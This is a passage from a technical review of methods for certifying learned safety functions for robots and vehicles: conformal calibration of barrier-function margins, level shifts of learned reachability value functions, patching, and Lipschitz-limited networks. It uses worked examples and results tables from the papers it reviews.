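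Without a margin, the network for the flying vehicle certified states beyond the fence, and the network for the ground vehicle certified part of the obstacle. The calibrated functions made neither error in the slices the paper plots. For the ground vehicle, the calibrated function also certified a larger set than a baseline that limits the network's Lipschitz constant and needs dense samples. Tayal and colleagues report that this dense sampling was intractable for the flying vehicle and the robot, so the six- and eight-dimensional tests have no verified baseline for comparison.

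The size comparison depends on how much data the baseline received, which differs between two versions of the paper. In one, all the ground-vehicle networks were trained on 20,000 samples. In the other, the baseline was trained on 54 million. With only 20,000 samples, the baseline would need a much larger margin to cover the gaps between them, so a small certified set would be expected. If it had 54 million and still certified a smaller set, the result favours calibration more strongly. CP-NCBF would also have used less than a hundredth as many states, even with 300,000 calibration samples.

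The slices show easy states. The flying vehicle is upright and motionless in its slice, but the difficult states are those where it is tilted and moving fast towards the fence. In the robot's slice, the obstacle is at rest. Tayal and colleagues also ran both systems in a physics simulator at the 99.5 per cent level. A small drone followed a reference path without crossing the fence, and the robot walked past a moving obstacle. These runs show that the filters work on the chosen routes.

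They also found that q̂ fell as the training set grew, which suggests that the networks improved, although q̂ also shrinks when a network's output is smaller overall. q̂ rose with stricter safety levels because, by definition, a stricter level selects a higher-ranked score from the same list.

### One margin for each condition

In CPED-NCBF, MS and colleagues adapt this method to expert demonstrations. They label states as Robey and colleagues did and calibrate each condition on its own region, which gives three quantiles and three margins.

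The error noted earlier in their printed minimisation has no effect in practice, because their algorithm sets each margin to the matching quantile without solving the minimisation.

The confidence level in their theorem needs correcting. The theorem requires the Beta condition for each region with the same β, then concludes that all three bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − β. Each bound can fail with probability β, so the chance that at least one fails may be almost 3β. They divide α by three, but this changes the rank l and hence the quantile, not the confidence level. Using β/3 for each region fixes the problem and, with ε = β = 0.001 and l = 1, raises the number of samples needed per region from 6,905 to 8,003. CP-NCBF avoids the problem by calibrating the maximum of the three scores, so only one bound has to hold.

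In their first test, MS and colleagues used the planar system of Robey and colleagues to compare a network whose margin they fixed in advance with one whose margins came from calibration. They tested both on trajectories with radii from 0.1 to 3.1. Calibration helped at all three training-set sizes. With 390 samples, the fixed-margin network was unsafe at every radius, while the calibrated one was safe up to a radius of 1.1. With 650 samples, the fixed-margin network was safe up to 0.7 and the calibrated one up to 2.5. With 1,430 samples, the limits were 1.1 and 2.7.

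Their second test simulated 100 trajectories of a unicycle model, a vehicle that controls its speed and turning rate. The last column below gives the standard error of the difference between the two safety rates, assuming 100 independent runs for each.

| Training samples | Fixed margin | Calibrated margins | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 98.8% | +8.3 | 3.1 |
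| 5,000 | 98.1% | 99.1% | +1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 99.4% | −0.3 | 0.9 |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than chance would explain. The second amounts to one run in a hundred and the third to less than one. To make the second difference twice its standard error would take about 1,100 runs per method, and the third about 4,000. MS and colleagues read the last row as a slight advantage for the fixed margin, which they attribute to a more exact approximation of the barrier with plentiful data. The data do not support any ranking in that row. (A rate of 90.5 per cent is also impossible with exactly 100 runs that each count as safe or unsafe, so the rates must average over something more.)

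Even with more runs, the comparison would be uncertain, because the table gives one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training, and two networks trained in the same way can differ by more than a point. MS and colleagues also don't state the size of the fixed margin. At 1,000 samples the calibrated margins were large, and they say these margins made the barrier highly conservative. A larger fixed margin might have done as well. They report no measure of how much the filters interfered or how often the vehicle reached its goal, so it is unknown how much performance was given up for the gain in safety at 1,000 samples.

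Small data sets also limit the guarantee. If none of 390 calibration samples shows a violation, the guarantee at 99.9 per cent confidence is only that at most 1.8 per cent of the states fail.

### A fraction of states is not every state

A violation level of 0.1 per cent can be a significant fraction of the unsafe region. In the ground-vehicle test of Tayal and colleagues, the position ranges over a square with sides of 4 units, and the unsafe region is a square in the middle with sides of 0.4, so the obstacle fills 1 per cent of the state space. An allowance of 0.1 per cent equals a tenth of the obstacle, and one of 0.5 per cent equals half. At a level of 99.99 per cent, the allowance is 0.01 per cent, or a hundredth of the obstacle.

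The failing states may also be concentrated around the obstacle. A ring about 0.01 units wide around it, taken at every heading, makes up 0.1 per cent of the state space. Suppose the certified set reaches up to the obstacle and the derivative condition fails throughout this ring. Then 99.9 per cent of states would still meet every condition, but every path into the obstacle would cross the ring. Real violations may well be scattered more harmlessly, but the guarantee doesn't exclude this pattern. The pattern is plausible because both the sign and the slope of h have to be right at the edge of the certified set.

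A running system also visits many states. If each control step were an independent random draw with a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching a failing state, a run of 1,000 steps would reach at least one with a probability of 63 per cent. Consecutive states of a vehicle are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. A controller tuned for speed keeps the vehicle near the edge of the safe set much of the time, where the filter has to intervene, while uniform calibration samples are mostly far from that edge.

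It is possible to get from a fraction to every state by bringing back the Lipschitz constant. Take a domain that is a cube with sides of length 1 and n state variables, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose calibration shows that the score is at most −γ on all but a fraction ε of the cube. If the score were positive at some state x, it would be above −γ everywhere within γ/L of x. Away from the cube's faces, those states fill a smaller cube with volume (2γ/L)ⁿ. This volume cannot exceed ε, so no such x exists if

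γ ≥ (L/2)·ε^(1/n).

This is the worst-case bound L·η with the covering radius η replaced by ε^(1/n)/2. For ε = 0.001, the required margin is 0.016·L with two state variables and 0.21·L with eight. Reducing the margin to 0.05·L with eight variables requires ε = 10⁻⁸ and about 690 million calibration samples, while a grid that gives the same margin has 100 million points. Conformal prediction is therefore independent of dimension only if the designer accepts a guarantee about a fraction of the states rather than all of them.

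### A new network needs new samples

The calibration bound holds only for the network that the designer calibrated. Retraining with γ = q̂ produces a different network, which may fail at different states. The old calibration samples are also not independent of the new network, since they determined the margin used to train it. A guarantee for the retrained network therefore requires new calibration samples.

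Both papers describe calibration as part of a loop, but their printed algorithms calibrate only once. The algorithms compute the quantile, retrain until the training loss is zero, and return the result. Tayal and colleagues' theorem applies to the network before the adjustment, so it doesn't establish their claim that the adjusted function meets its conditions on all but a fraction ε of the states with confidence 1 − β. They acknowledge in a remark that q̂ does not give the ideal margin.

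No theorem guarantees that retraining with q̂ removes the violations, and none could without further assumptions. Suppose the first network meets its conditions at every training sample, with scores of −0.001 or lower, and calibration gives q̂ = 0.02. The designer sets γ = 0.02 and retrains. Scaling up the network's output, as in the earlier example, can bring the new loss to zero without removing any violations. A factor of 20 is enough, and it raises q̂ to 0.4. Another round could raise q̂ to 8. Gradient descent will not necessarily scale the output this way, but the loss does not prevent it.

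In other cases, no amount of margin can help because the labels are wrong. In the flying-vehicle test, a state counts as safe if the vehicle's position is at least 0.2 units from the fence, whatever its tilt and speed. This includes a vehicle upside down, 0.2 units above the lower fence and falling at 2 units per second. It reaches the fence in under a tenth of a second and cannot be saved unless its motors can reverse their thrust or turn it more than a quarter turn in that time. If they can't, no function can be valid with these labels, and retraining can only move the violations or squeeze them into a thinner layer.

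The procedure should therefore end with a calibration, after all training is finished. If the final network passes on fresh samples, the guarantee applies to it whether the margin came from q̂, a grid search or a guess.

Repeated attempts require a stricter β. A designer who retrains and recalibrates until a network passes has several chances to be misled by a lucky draw, and after k attempts the risk may be as high as kβ. If ten attempts are planned, using β/10 for each keeps the total risk to at most β. At ε = β = 0.001, this raises the number of fresh samples per attempt from 6,905 to 9,206. If the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance, the designer can use β/2 for the first, β/4 for the second, and so on, which adds up to less than β. Each halving requires only about 693 more samples.

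Several networks can also share one calibration set, provided they are all trained before it is drawn. The designer could train ten networks with ten different margins, then draw 9,206 states and score every network on them. If each network's guarantee uses β/10, all ten guarantees hold together with 99.9 per cent confidence. The designer can then choose the passing network that certifies the most states. This allows a direct comparison of margins instead of a sequence of guesses, but the designer must train all ten networks even if the first would have been good enough.

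### Drawing the samples where they matter

More samples reduce ε, but uniform sampling is inefficient for checking a small region. Showing that the ground vehicle's network certifies at most 0.1 per cent of the obstacle would require an ε of 0.00001 and about 690,000 uniformly sampled states, almost all of them outside the obstacle. Sampling only inside the obstacle requires 6,905 states. MS and colleagues gain the same advantage by calibrating each condition on its own region, so that each ε is a fraction of that region.

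The same approach works for the edge of the certified set. After training, the designer can draw states from the whole domain, keep only those where h lies between zero and a small positive value, and check the derivative condition there. ε is then a share of the layer just inside the edge, much like the share of the boundary that Qin and colleagues certify. Failures along the whole edge could no longer be missed because they occupy only a small fraction of the state space. The layer moves when the network changes, so the designer must draw new samples after each retraining.

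MS and colleagues also sample densely near the boundary, using radial bands around the transition from unsafe to safe. They add states from recorded expert paths and split every set into a training part and a test part. A guarantee computed from the test part holds for new states drawn in the same way. If both parts contain states from the same recorded paths, the test states have close neighbours in the training set, so they may produce lower violation scores than states on a path the expert has not yet driven. Setting aside whole paths for calibration would avoid this, but each path would count as a single sample.

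The designer can also use whole runs as samples. After fixing the function and the filter, the designer draws random starting states, simulates a run of length T from each, and gives each run one score, such as its worst violation. If 6,905 runs all pass, then with 99.9 per cent confidence at least 99.9 per cent of starting states lead to a safe run. This handles the 1,000-step problem, because a run counts as a failure even if only one of its steps goes wrong. States that fail also no longer matter if no run visits them. The guarantee ends at time T, whereas a valid barrier function keeps the system safe for ever. The guarantee also depends on the distribution of starting states and on the controller that produced the runs.

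### When the margin changes the controller

When a designer calibrates the margin on whole runs, the controller determines which states appear in the sample. If the resulting margin changes the controller, the old runs no longer represent the new ones. Calibrating on uniformly sampled states avoids this problem because their distribution does not depend on the controller.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, study this problem for margins against model error. They take a barrier function h as given and assume an imperfect model f̂ of the dynamics. The filter enforces

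∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) + c·h(x) ≥ r·‖∇h(x)‖,

which keeps the system safe as long as the model's error stays at or below r along the run. An earlier method records runs under some controller, finds the worst model error in each, and sets r to a high quantile of these errors. That is a valid bound for the controller that made the recordings, but the filter with its new margin r is a different controller.

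They give an example in which the calibrated margin causes the failure. The state x is safe when x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The model says that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so every control moves x in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. The recorded controller always applies u = −0.3. This moves x upwards, so all the recorded runs, which start between 0 and 1 and last two seconds, are safe. The model error grows as x rises, and its 90 per cent quantile over the runs is r = 1.34.

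With c = 0.5, the filter must apply a control of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.84 for x between 0 and 1. The model predicts that such a strong control will raise x, but it lowers x, and every run leaves the safe region in less than 0.75 seconds. With r = 0, the same filter would have been harmless, because it would have allowed controls of zero or below throughout, and these never lower x. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but it shows that a larger margin can make the system less safe.

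Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by changing the margin in steps and limiting how much each step can alter the errors. In every round, they collect new runs under the current margin r_old and compute the quantile q̂ of the worst model errors. They then need a constant K such that changing r by some amount changes the worst error of any run by at most K times that amount. The new margin must satisfy

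r_new ≥ q̂ + K·|r_new − r_old|.

The last term allows for the shift that the update itself causes. If K is below 1, the smallest solution has a closed form. With r_old = 1 and K = 0.2, the margin can fall only to 0.58 if the measured q̂ is 0.5, and must rise to 1.25 if q̂ is 1.2. If K is below one third, the margins settle, up to the sampling error in q̂, near a fixed point where the margin equals the quantile of the errors it produces.

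Each update guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs, that a new run under the new controller stays in the certified set until time T with probability at least 1 − α. But the method again relies on Lipschitz constants. K depends on those of the true dynamics, the model and the controller, and the paper's bound on K grows exponentially with T, so it may be too large to be useful for long runs. The designer can estimate part of K from data, but this lowers the confidence and brings back the difficulty of bounding a Lipschitz constant from samples.

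Their sample-size formula also requires many more runs than the Beta condition. It requires α to exceed √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of runs. For α = δ = 0.001, this means more than 3.4 million runs per round, compared with 6,905 under the Beta condition with l = 1. For α = 0.1 and the same δ, the numbers are 346 and 66. The safety guarantee for a single update also seems to hold under the Beta condition, since that step of the proof needs only a valid quantile for the old controller.

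A designer who doesn't need a guarantee at every update can avoid K. The designer chooses r, builds the filter with it, holds that filter fixed, and records fresh runs. If the high quantile of the model errors in those runs is at most r, the margin was large enough for the controller that uses it. This is the same remedy as recalibrating a retrained network, and it needs no bound on how the controller responds to the margin. But it can only accept or reject a given r, and the designer has to run each filter on the real system, or on a faithful simulation of it, to learn whether its r is accepted.

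Even the guarantee of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues covers only one of the two sources of error in a learned barrier function. It requires h to be valid for the model with margin r at every state of the domain, including those between the training samples. If h is a neural network, the designer still has to establish its validity separately.

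## Shifting a learned value function after training

A designer can also leave the trained network unchanged and use simulated runs to choose a level shift. Researchers do this mostly with networks that approximate the safety value function of reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can reach or avoid. The exact value function remains valid under any shift, but this is not true of valid barrier functions in general. A learned approximation can lose this property even if its errors are tiny.

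### The closest approach to danger

Let l(x) be the clearance at state x. For the car, this is the distance to the lorry, which becomes negative once they overlap. Every run has a smallest clearance, and the value function is the best one the controller can achieve from x:

V(x) = the maximum over control signals of the minimum over s ≥ 0 of l(x(s)).

Suppose the car is d metres from the lorry, moves at speed v and can brake at up to a m/s². Its best option is to brake fully, which stops it in v²/(2a) metres, so V = d − v²/(2a). At 10 m/s with a = 5, stopping takes 10 metres, so a car 12 metres away has a value of 2.

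The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest collision-free invariant set. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) points out that this set therefore contains the certified set of any barrier function for the same problem.

The sets V ≥ r at higher levels r are invariant too. Suppose V(x) ≥ r and the controller applies the best control signal from x, assuming one exists. The clearance then stays at or above r forever. From any later state on this run, the controller can apply the rest of the signal, so the value there is also at least r and the run never leaves the set.

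In terms of slopes, wherever V is differentiable, some allowed control keeps it from falling. V − δ therefore meets the derivative condition at every state with V ≥ δ, whatever κ is. The filter still lets the car give up clearance until V reaches δ. There it must brake fully, and it stops δ metres short of the lorry. (For x' = −x, the earlier counterexample, the closest approach is zero from every safe state, so any positive shift leaves an empty set.)

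All this requires an infinite horizon. If V covers only the next T seconds, a high value may just mean that the danger is more than T seconds away. For example, a car without brakes that is 25 metres from the lorry and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a one-second value of 15. A second later its value is 5, and it crashes 1.5 seconds after that.

Learning errors also invalidate the argument. Suppose a network learns Ṽ = V + 0.01·sin(10d), which is never wrong by more than a centimetre. Full braking keeps V constant, but the sine term changes at the rate −0.1·v·cos(10d) however hard the car brakes. Wherever the cosine is positive, which is on about half of the edge of any set Ṽ ≥ δ, no allowed control stops Ṽ from falling, because even full braking cannot increase V to offset a small error in the slope.

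But a car that starts with Ṽ ≥ δ and brakes fully stops at least δ − 0.01 metres from the lorry. As in the earlier counterexample, the shifted set is safe to start in but not invariant.

### Finding the shift by simulation

In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) choose the shift for DeepReach, which trains a network with sine activations to satisfy the differential equation for V over a finite horizon T. The network also gives a controller that picks, at each state, the control that raises Ṽ fastest. If this controller fails from a state that Ṽ rates as safe, the rating is unreliable.

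The ideal δ is the highest learned value of any state from which the learned controller fails within T. By definition, the controller is safe from every state above δ. Finding this maximum exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so Lin and Bansal approximate it by sampling:

1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above the current threshold. In the first round, draw from all states.
2. Simulate a run of length T from each state under the learned controller.
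3. If any runs fail, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among their starting states and go back to step 1.
4. If no run fails, stop and use the threshold as δ.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states above δ are then unsafe, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, each round uses N = 75,683 samples. The binomial condition from the previous section requires only about 36,800 samples for a batch without failures. The extra samples more than offset the added risk from trying several rounds, and the procedure usually stops after three or four.

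| System | State variables | δ | Learned safe set removed | Failures in a million fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding an obstacle, undertrained network | 3 | 0.3728 | not reported | 3 |
| Car avoiding an obstacle, well-trained network | 3 | −0.0016 | 0% | 32 |
| Car reaching a goal | 3 | not reported | 10% | not reported |
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | not reported | 26% | 5 |
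| Rocket landing | 6 | not reported | not reported | 5 |

Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training the first network after 8,000 passes instead of 100,000. Its shift of 0.3728 is large. Applying it to the exact value function would have the same effect as growing the obstacle's radius from 0.25 to 0.62. The well-trained network got a negative shift, which means it was slightly too cautious and the procedure could enlarge its safe set.

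They interpret the 26 per cent loss for the three cars as a sign that learned functions are less accurate in higher dimensions. That is plausible, but the comparison involves only three networks and two kinds of task.

The threshold can also come from an error analysis instead of simulated runs. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) adds up bounds on the errors of its numerical scheme to get a total error bound E. It classifies a state as safe only if the computed value is above E, unsafe only if it is below −E, and undetermined in between. The bound holds at all states simultaneously with a chosen probability, but E includes a linearisation error that more computation does not reduce.

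### How one bad region sets the shift

The undertrained network failed mainly when the car's heading was close to π. At other headings it was almost accurate, but the uniform shift removed safe states there too. A single badly learned region is enough to cause this, because δ depends only on the highest-valued failure.

It also makes δ depend on which states happen to be sampled. Suppose that a millionth of the states have a learned value of 0.5 but still fail, and all other failures have values below 0.05. A batch of 75,683 states has a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of the failures at 0.5. Most designers would therefore find a δ below 0.05, but a few would find 0.5 for the same network. With ten million samples, almost everyone would find 0.5. More simulation makes this method more cautious and cannot recover a larger set at the same ε.

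In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lin and Bansal remove this sensitivity by tolerating some failures. The designer fixes a threshold, simulates runs from N states above it and counts the failures, k. The designer then finds the smallest ε that satisfies the binomial condition from the previous section with l = k + 1. If that ε is too large, the designer tries a higher threshold.

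For the three cars, lowering the safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent raised the certified volume by 45 per cent, from 0.56 to 0.81. In one set, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures among 3,684,118 sampled states, or about one in 5,000. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, that count supports a safety level of about 99.97 per cent, which matches the level for the larger set.

The volume added by lowering the threshold is riskier than the enlarged set as a whole. The guarantee allows 0.026 per cent of the enlarged set to be unsafe. If all of that lies in the added volume, about one in 1,200 states there is unsafe.

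Tolerating failures does not help if a network ranks the states badly. A shift keeps the order of the learned values, so it can separate safe states from unsafe ones only if the unsafe ones mostly have lower values. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) still uses a uniform shift and reports how much volume remains after the shift at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰.

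| Method | Two cars in a narrow passage: learned → verified volume | Quadrotor at a gate: learned → verified volume |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4.99% → 3.76% | 3.73% → 3.65% |
| DeepReachMPC | 0.67% → 0% | 2.06% → 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.19% → 0% | 67.67% → 0% |

The systems have ten and thirteen state variables, and the volumes are shares of the whole state space. In both tasks, no controller can succeed from most random starting states, so even the best volumes are small. The shift removed a quarter of the learned volume in the first task and 2 per cent in the second. For the other two methods, no threshold left a set that passed, even with a failure rate of 1 per cent allowed. DeepReachMPC comes from *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), which uses the same kind of shift to correct its networks.

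### A value function with an adjustable discount

A controller that never lets V fall would brake fully all the time, even far from the lorry. In Reachability Barrier Networks, Kim and colleagues build the relaxed derivative condition into the value function itself:

V_c(x, t) = the maximum over control signals of the minimum over s from t to T of e^(c(s−t))·l(x(s)).

The factor grows with time, so a small clearance later in the run lowers the value less. At c = 0, V_c is the ordinary value function. For c above zero, the best control may let V_c fall at a rate of up to c·V_c, which is the relaxed condition with κ(h) = ch. The factor is always positive, so the exact functions have the same zero level for every c. The network takes c as an input, so the designer can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining.

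With the discount, a shift is no longer harmless even if the network is exact, because the discounted value function V_c satisfies the relaxed condition. For x' = −x with l(x) = x and c = 1, V_c is h(x) = x, the function in the earlier counterexample.

Kim and colleagues choose δ from three million simulated runs of three cars, citing Lin and Bansal's method. They bound the share of truly unsafe states among those whose learned value exceeds δ to less than ε. They use safety levels of 98.5 to 99.5 per cent because stricter levels would let outliers make the shift too large. These levels allow 5 to 15 unsafe states per thousand, whereas Lin and Bansal allowed at most one per thousand in their first study.

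The shift δ required for a given safety level grew with c. Kim and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive control, which lets the cars come closer together. But their procedure compares the learned discounted value at the start of each run with the undiscounted smallest clearance on that run. These can differ even without any learning error. For x' = −x with c = 1 and a one-second horizon, a run from x = 1 has a discounted value of 1 but a smallest clearance of 0.37. Part of the increase in δ may therefore come from the discount.

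The share of safe starting states that the shifted function rejects is easier to compare across discounts. In this table, "wrongly accepted" means the function classified the start as safe but the run ended in a collision, and "wrongly rejected" means it classified the start as unsafe but the run had no collision. Each cell gives the share of runs before and after the shift.

| c | Learned controller: wrongly accepted | Learned controller: wrongly rejected | Filter: wrongly accepted | Filter: wrongly rejected |
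|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 7.4% | 0.8% → 0% | 0% → 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 10.0% | 1.4% → 0% | 0% → 12.0% |
| 1 | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 11.2% | 2.2% → 0% | 0% → 16.0% |

The guarantee does not extend to the filter. Kim and colleagues estimated δ from runs in which the learned controller only had to avoid collisions. In the filter, another controller drives towards its goal until the constraint stops it, so the cars visit different states. Before the shift, the learned controller had no collisions when it started from accepted states, but the filter had some, and it had more as c increased.

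The shift removed all the filter's collisions in these tests. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 runs per setting. Even with no collisions in 500 runs, the true collision rate could be 0.6 per cent. A guarantee for the filter would require estimating δ from runs of the filter itself.

The horizon is another limit, because Kim and colleagues trained on a horizon of one second but ran their hardware trials for 60 seconds. Three robots drove for five minutes at each setting. At c = 0 they had no collisions inside the trained region and reached 12.6 goals per minute. At c = 0.5 they had one such collision and reached 29.2 goals per minute, and at c = 1 they had four and reached 30.6. Kim and colleagues list these results under the name of the unshifted network, so the results are evidence about the discount, not the shift.

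### Correcting only where the function is wrong

Lin and Bansal tried separate shifts for different regions of the undertrained car network. They trained a second network on a million simulated runs to predict how badly each starting state would fail, divided its predictions into ten ranges and estimated a δ for each range. The certified set of starting states was 35 per cent larger by volume than with the uniform shift. However, a function with ten different offsets jumps where the ranges meet, so a filter that relies on its gradient cannot use it directly.

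Retraining can also change how the value function ranks states. In their second study, Lin and Bansal simulated runs under the learned controller and trained the network further to predict the smallest clearance on each run. They weighted dangerous overestimates a thousand times as heavily as cautious underestimates, so the training focused on states the network had overrated. They then chose a new threshold at 99.99 per cent safety.

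| System | Certified volume before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

The advantage over a shift is clearest in the last case, where no threshold had worked for the original network. The controller stays the same, so the gain comes entirely from recognising more of the states from which it already succeeded. Feng and colleagues include a similar step during training, adding a penalty for states that the network classifies as safe but whose simulated runs fail.

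Neither method makes the certified set invariant. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) presents HJ-PATCH, an algorithm that aims to do this by recomputing the value function h only near the set's edge. It places a grid over the state space and starts with the grid states where h is close to zero. If h falls at one of these states even under the best control, the algorithm lowers the value of h there. It then checks the neighbours of every state it has changed and continues until nothing near the edge changes. If it converges, the result on the grid is the largest invariant subset of the original certified set.

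They tested it on learned barrier functions for two quadcopter models, using each function to filter a controller that could be unsafe. The failure rates below are for a standard linear controller.

| State variables | Share of grid certified: learned → patched | Runs that failed: learned → patched |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.5% → 22.7% | 52.7% → 4.2% |
| 6 | 4.2% → 3.7% | 57.3% → 0.7% |

In the six-dimensional case, removing about an eighth of the certified states cut the failure rate by a factor of 80. The patch took about a hundredth of the computation needed to solve the problem on the whole grid.

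Some runs still failed, which Tonkens and colleagues attribute to the coarse grid. To cover the states between grid points, they suggest adding a disturbance proportional to the grid spacing and to the Lipschitz constant of the best rate of change. This is again the worst-case margin L·η. For the three cars, a grid with only ten points per variable would have a billion states.

Other methods try to make the function's errors conservative from the start. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) maximises the volume that the network classifies as safe, subject to an inequality version of the equation for V, and searches for counterexamples during training. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) uses recorded trajectories to construct a function that provably never exceeds the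 true value, so it excludes unsafe states without a shift. The proof uses bounds on how fast the dynamics change between the recorded states, and looser bounds give a smaller safe set.

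## Getting a proof with a smaller margin

A level shift chosen from simulated runs leaves some states without a guarantee. Using samples to prove that a function is valid at every state still requires a margin of about L·η, so a designer who wants to keep more of the safe set has to reduce that product. Limiting the network's steepness reduces L. Denser sampling reduces η, and sampling densely only where h leaves little room keeps the total number of samples down. The designer can also check whole regions of states instead of samples by computing how high each score can rise within a region.

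### Limiting the slope during training

Robey and colleagues measured L after training and retrained when it was too large. In *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (2024), Tayal, Zhang and colleagues instead limit L during training. They write limits on the Lipschitz constants of the network, its gradient and its second derivatives as matrix inequalities in the weights, and add penalties to the loss that keep these inequalities satisfied. Their systems are subject to random noise, which changes the expected value of h through h's curvature. The derivative score therefore contains second derivatives, and bounding the score's slope requires a bound on how fast they change. A function trained this way needs no separate verification, but the method needs densely spaced samples, which Tayal and colleagues later found intractable in six and eight dimensions.

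*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) builds the limit into the network itself. A control Lyapunov function V is used to prove stability, much as a barrier function is used to prove safety. V is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, and the controller makes it decrease everywhere outside a small ball around the target. If the region V ≤ r contains that ball and lies inside the domain, no run that starts in the region can leave it, so r − V ≥ 0 defines an invariant set.

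In the simplest version of their network, the training code divides each weight matrix by its norm, so no matrix can increase the distance between two inputs. The activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, so they can't increase it either. Multiplying both the input and the output by √L then caps the slope of the whole network at L, whatever weights training produces.

The same structure limits the curvature. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in size, and for a tanh network with H hidden layers Wei and colleagues obtain, in the notation used here,

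L_∇ ≤ 0.77·H·L_h^(3/2).

With L_h = 2 and two hidden layers, L_∇ is at most about 4.4. The earlier example, where L_q = 9, assumed 5. If everything else in that example stays the same, L_q falls to about 8.4. The designer therefore knows before training starts that a derivative margin of 0.42 is enough at η = 0.05.

Wei and colleagues also use margins, but only to guide training. They recommend starting with conservative offsets in the loss and gradually reducing them to prevent overfitting. Among the networks that meet the main conditions at every training sample with the offsets set to zero, their algorithm keeps the one with the largest estimated invariant region. The proof comes from a later check over boxes of states.

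Even with the slope limit, the invariant region for an inverted pendulum covered 72 per cent of the state space with one hidden layer in the network and 75 per cent with three. An earlier neural method covered 29 per cent and a standard linear controller 23 per cent. But the three methods use different controllers, so we can't credit the whole difference to the network.

### Whether a flatter function helps

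A designer can scale a Lyapunov function down, just like a barrier function, to meet any limit on L, but this leaves γ/L unchanged.

When Wei and colleagues halved the limit on V from 1 to 0.5, the longest part of the check for a six-variable quadrotor fell from 506 to 293 seconds. They warn that such a speedup is only apparent, because the checker uses a fixed absolute tolerance, and halving the function's height doubles that tolerance relative to the function. Very flat functions are also harder to train because their gradients nearly vanish.

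Flattening h helps when it reduces the slope in places where h doesn't need to be steep. In the corridor example, the outermost safe sample is 5 centimetres from the wall. Suppose h rises from the wall with slope 2, so that it reaches 0.1 at this sample, but has a slope of 10 somewhere in the middle. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole corridor is then 10, and the proof requires a margin of 0.5, which is more than the value of h at the outermost sample. Reducing the slope in the middle to 2 lowers the required margin to 0.1, which h reaches at that sample. Dividing the whole function by five would also lower the required margin to 0.1, but it would lower h at the outermost sample to 0.02, so the proof would still fail.

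Reducing L has a second effect, because the curvature bound falls faster than L. Going from L = 4 to L = 1 divides the bound on the slope by four but the bound on the curvature by eight. The network with the smaller L is smoother relative to its height, which lowers the margin that the derivative condition needs, but it can't bend as sharply. If the edge of the certified set curves around an obstacle with radius R, a slope of s at the edge requires a curvature of at least s/R. With two hidden layers and L = 1, the curvature is at most 1.54, so around an obstacle of radius 0.2 the slope can be at most 0.31, less than a third of the permitted slope, where h has to change sign. With L = 4, the slope there can be up to 2.5, or 62 per cent of the limit. Setting L too low therefore reduces the margin at the edge, even though it makes the Lipschitz constants look better.

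### More samples near the edge

The derivative condition leaves more room deep inside the certified set than at its edge, and *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* uses this to save samples. Its systems move in steps, from x to x⁺. At every sample, the designer checks

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x) + γ,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value h may lose in a step. The theorem then claims a weaker inequality for all certified states,

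h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − b)·h(x), with b ≥ a.

At a sample where h = r, the first inequality gives γ + (b − a)·r more than the second one asks for. This surplus is what the unsampled states nearby can use up. In a layer of the certified set where h is at least r, the proof therefore works if every state lies within

η(r) = (γ + (b − a)·r) / (L_h·(L_f + 1 − b))

of a sample from that layer. Here L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the step from x to x⁺ under the controller. At the edge r is zero and only γ is left, as in the ordinary proof. Setting b = a also brings back the ordinary proof, with the same spacing everywhere. Setting b = 1 claims only that the next state is still in the certified set, which is all that invariance requires.

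The method's test system has two state variables, with γ = 0.01, a = 0.2, L_h = 1.69 and L_f = 1.43. The highest value of h is about 1. With b = 0.4, the formula allows a covering radius of 0.0034 near the edge and 0.061 where h is highest, which is 18 times as large. The table compares one spacing for the whole set with a separate spacing for each layer.

| b | Samples, one spacing | Samples, spacing by layer | Layers | Reduction factor |
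|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 32 | 10.2 |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 11 | 18.5 |

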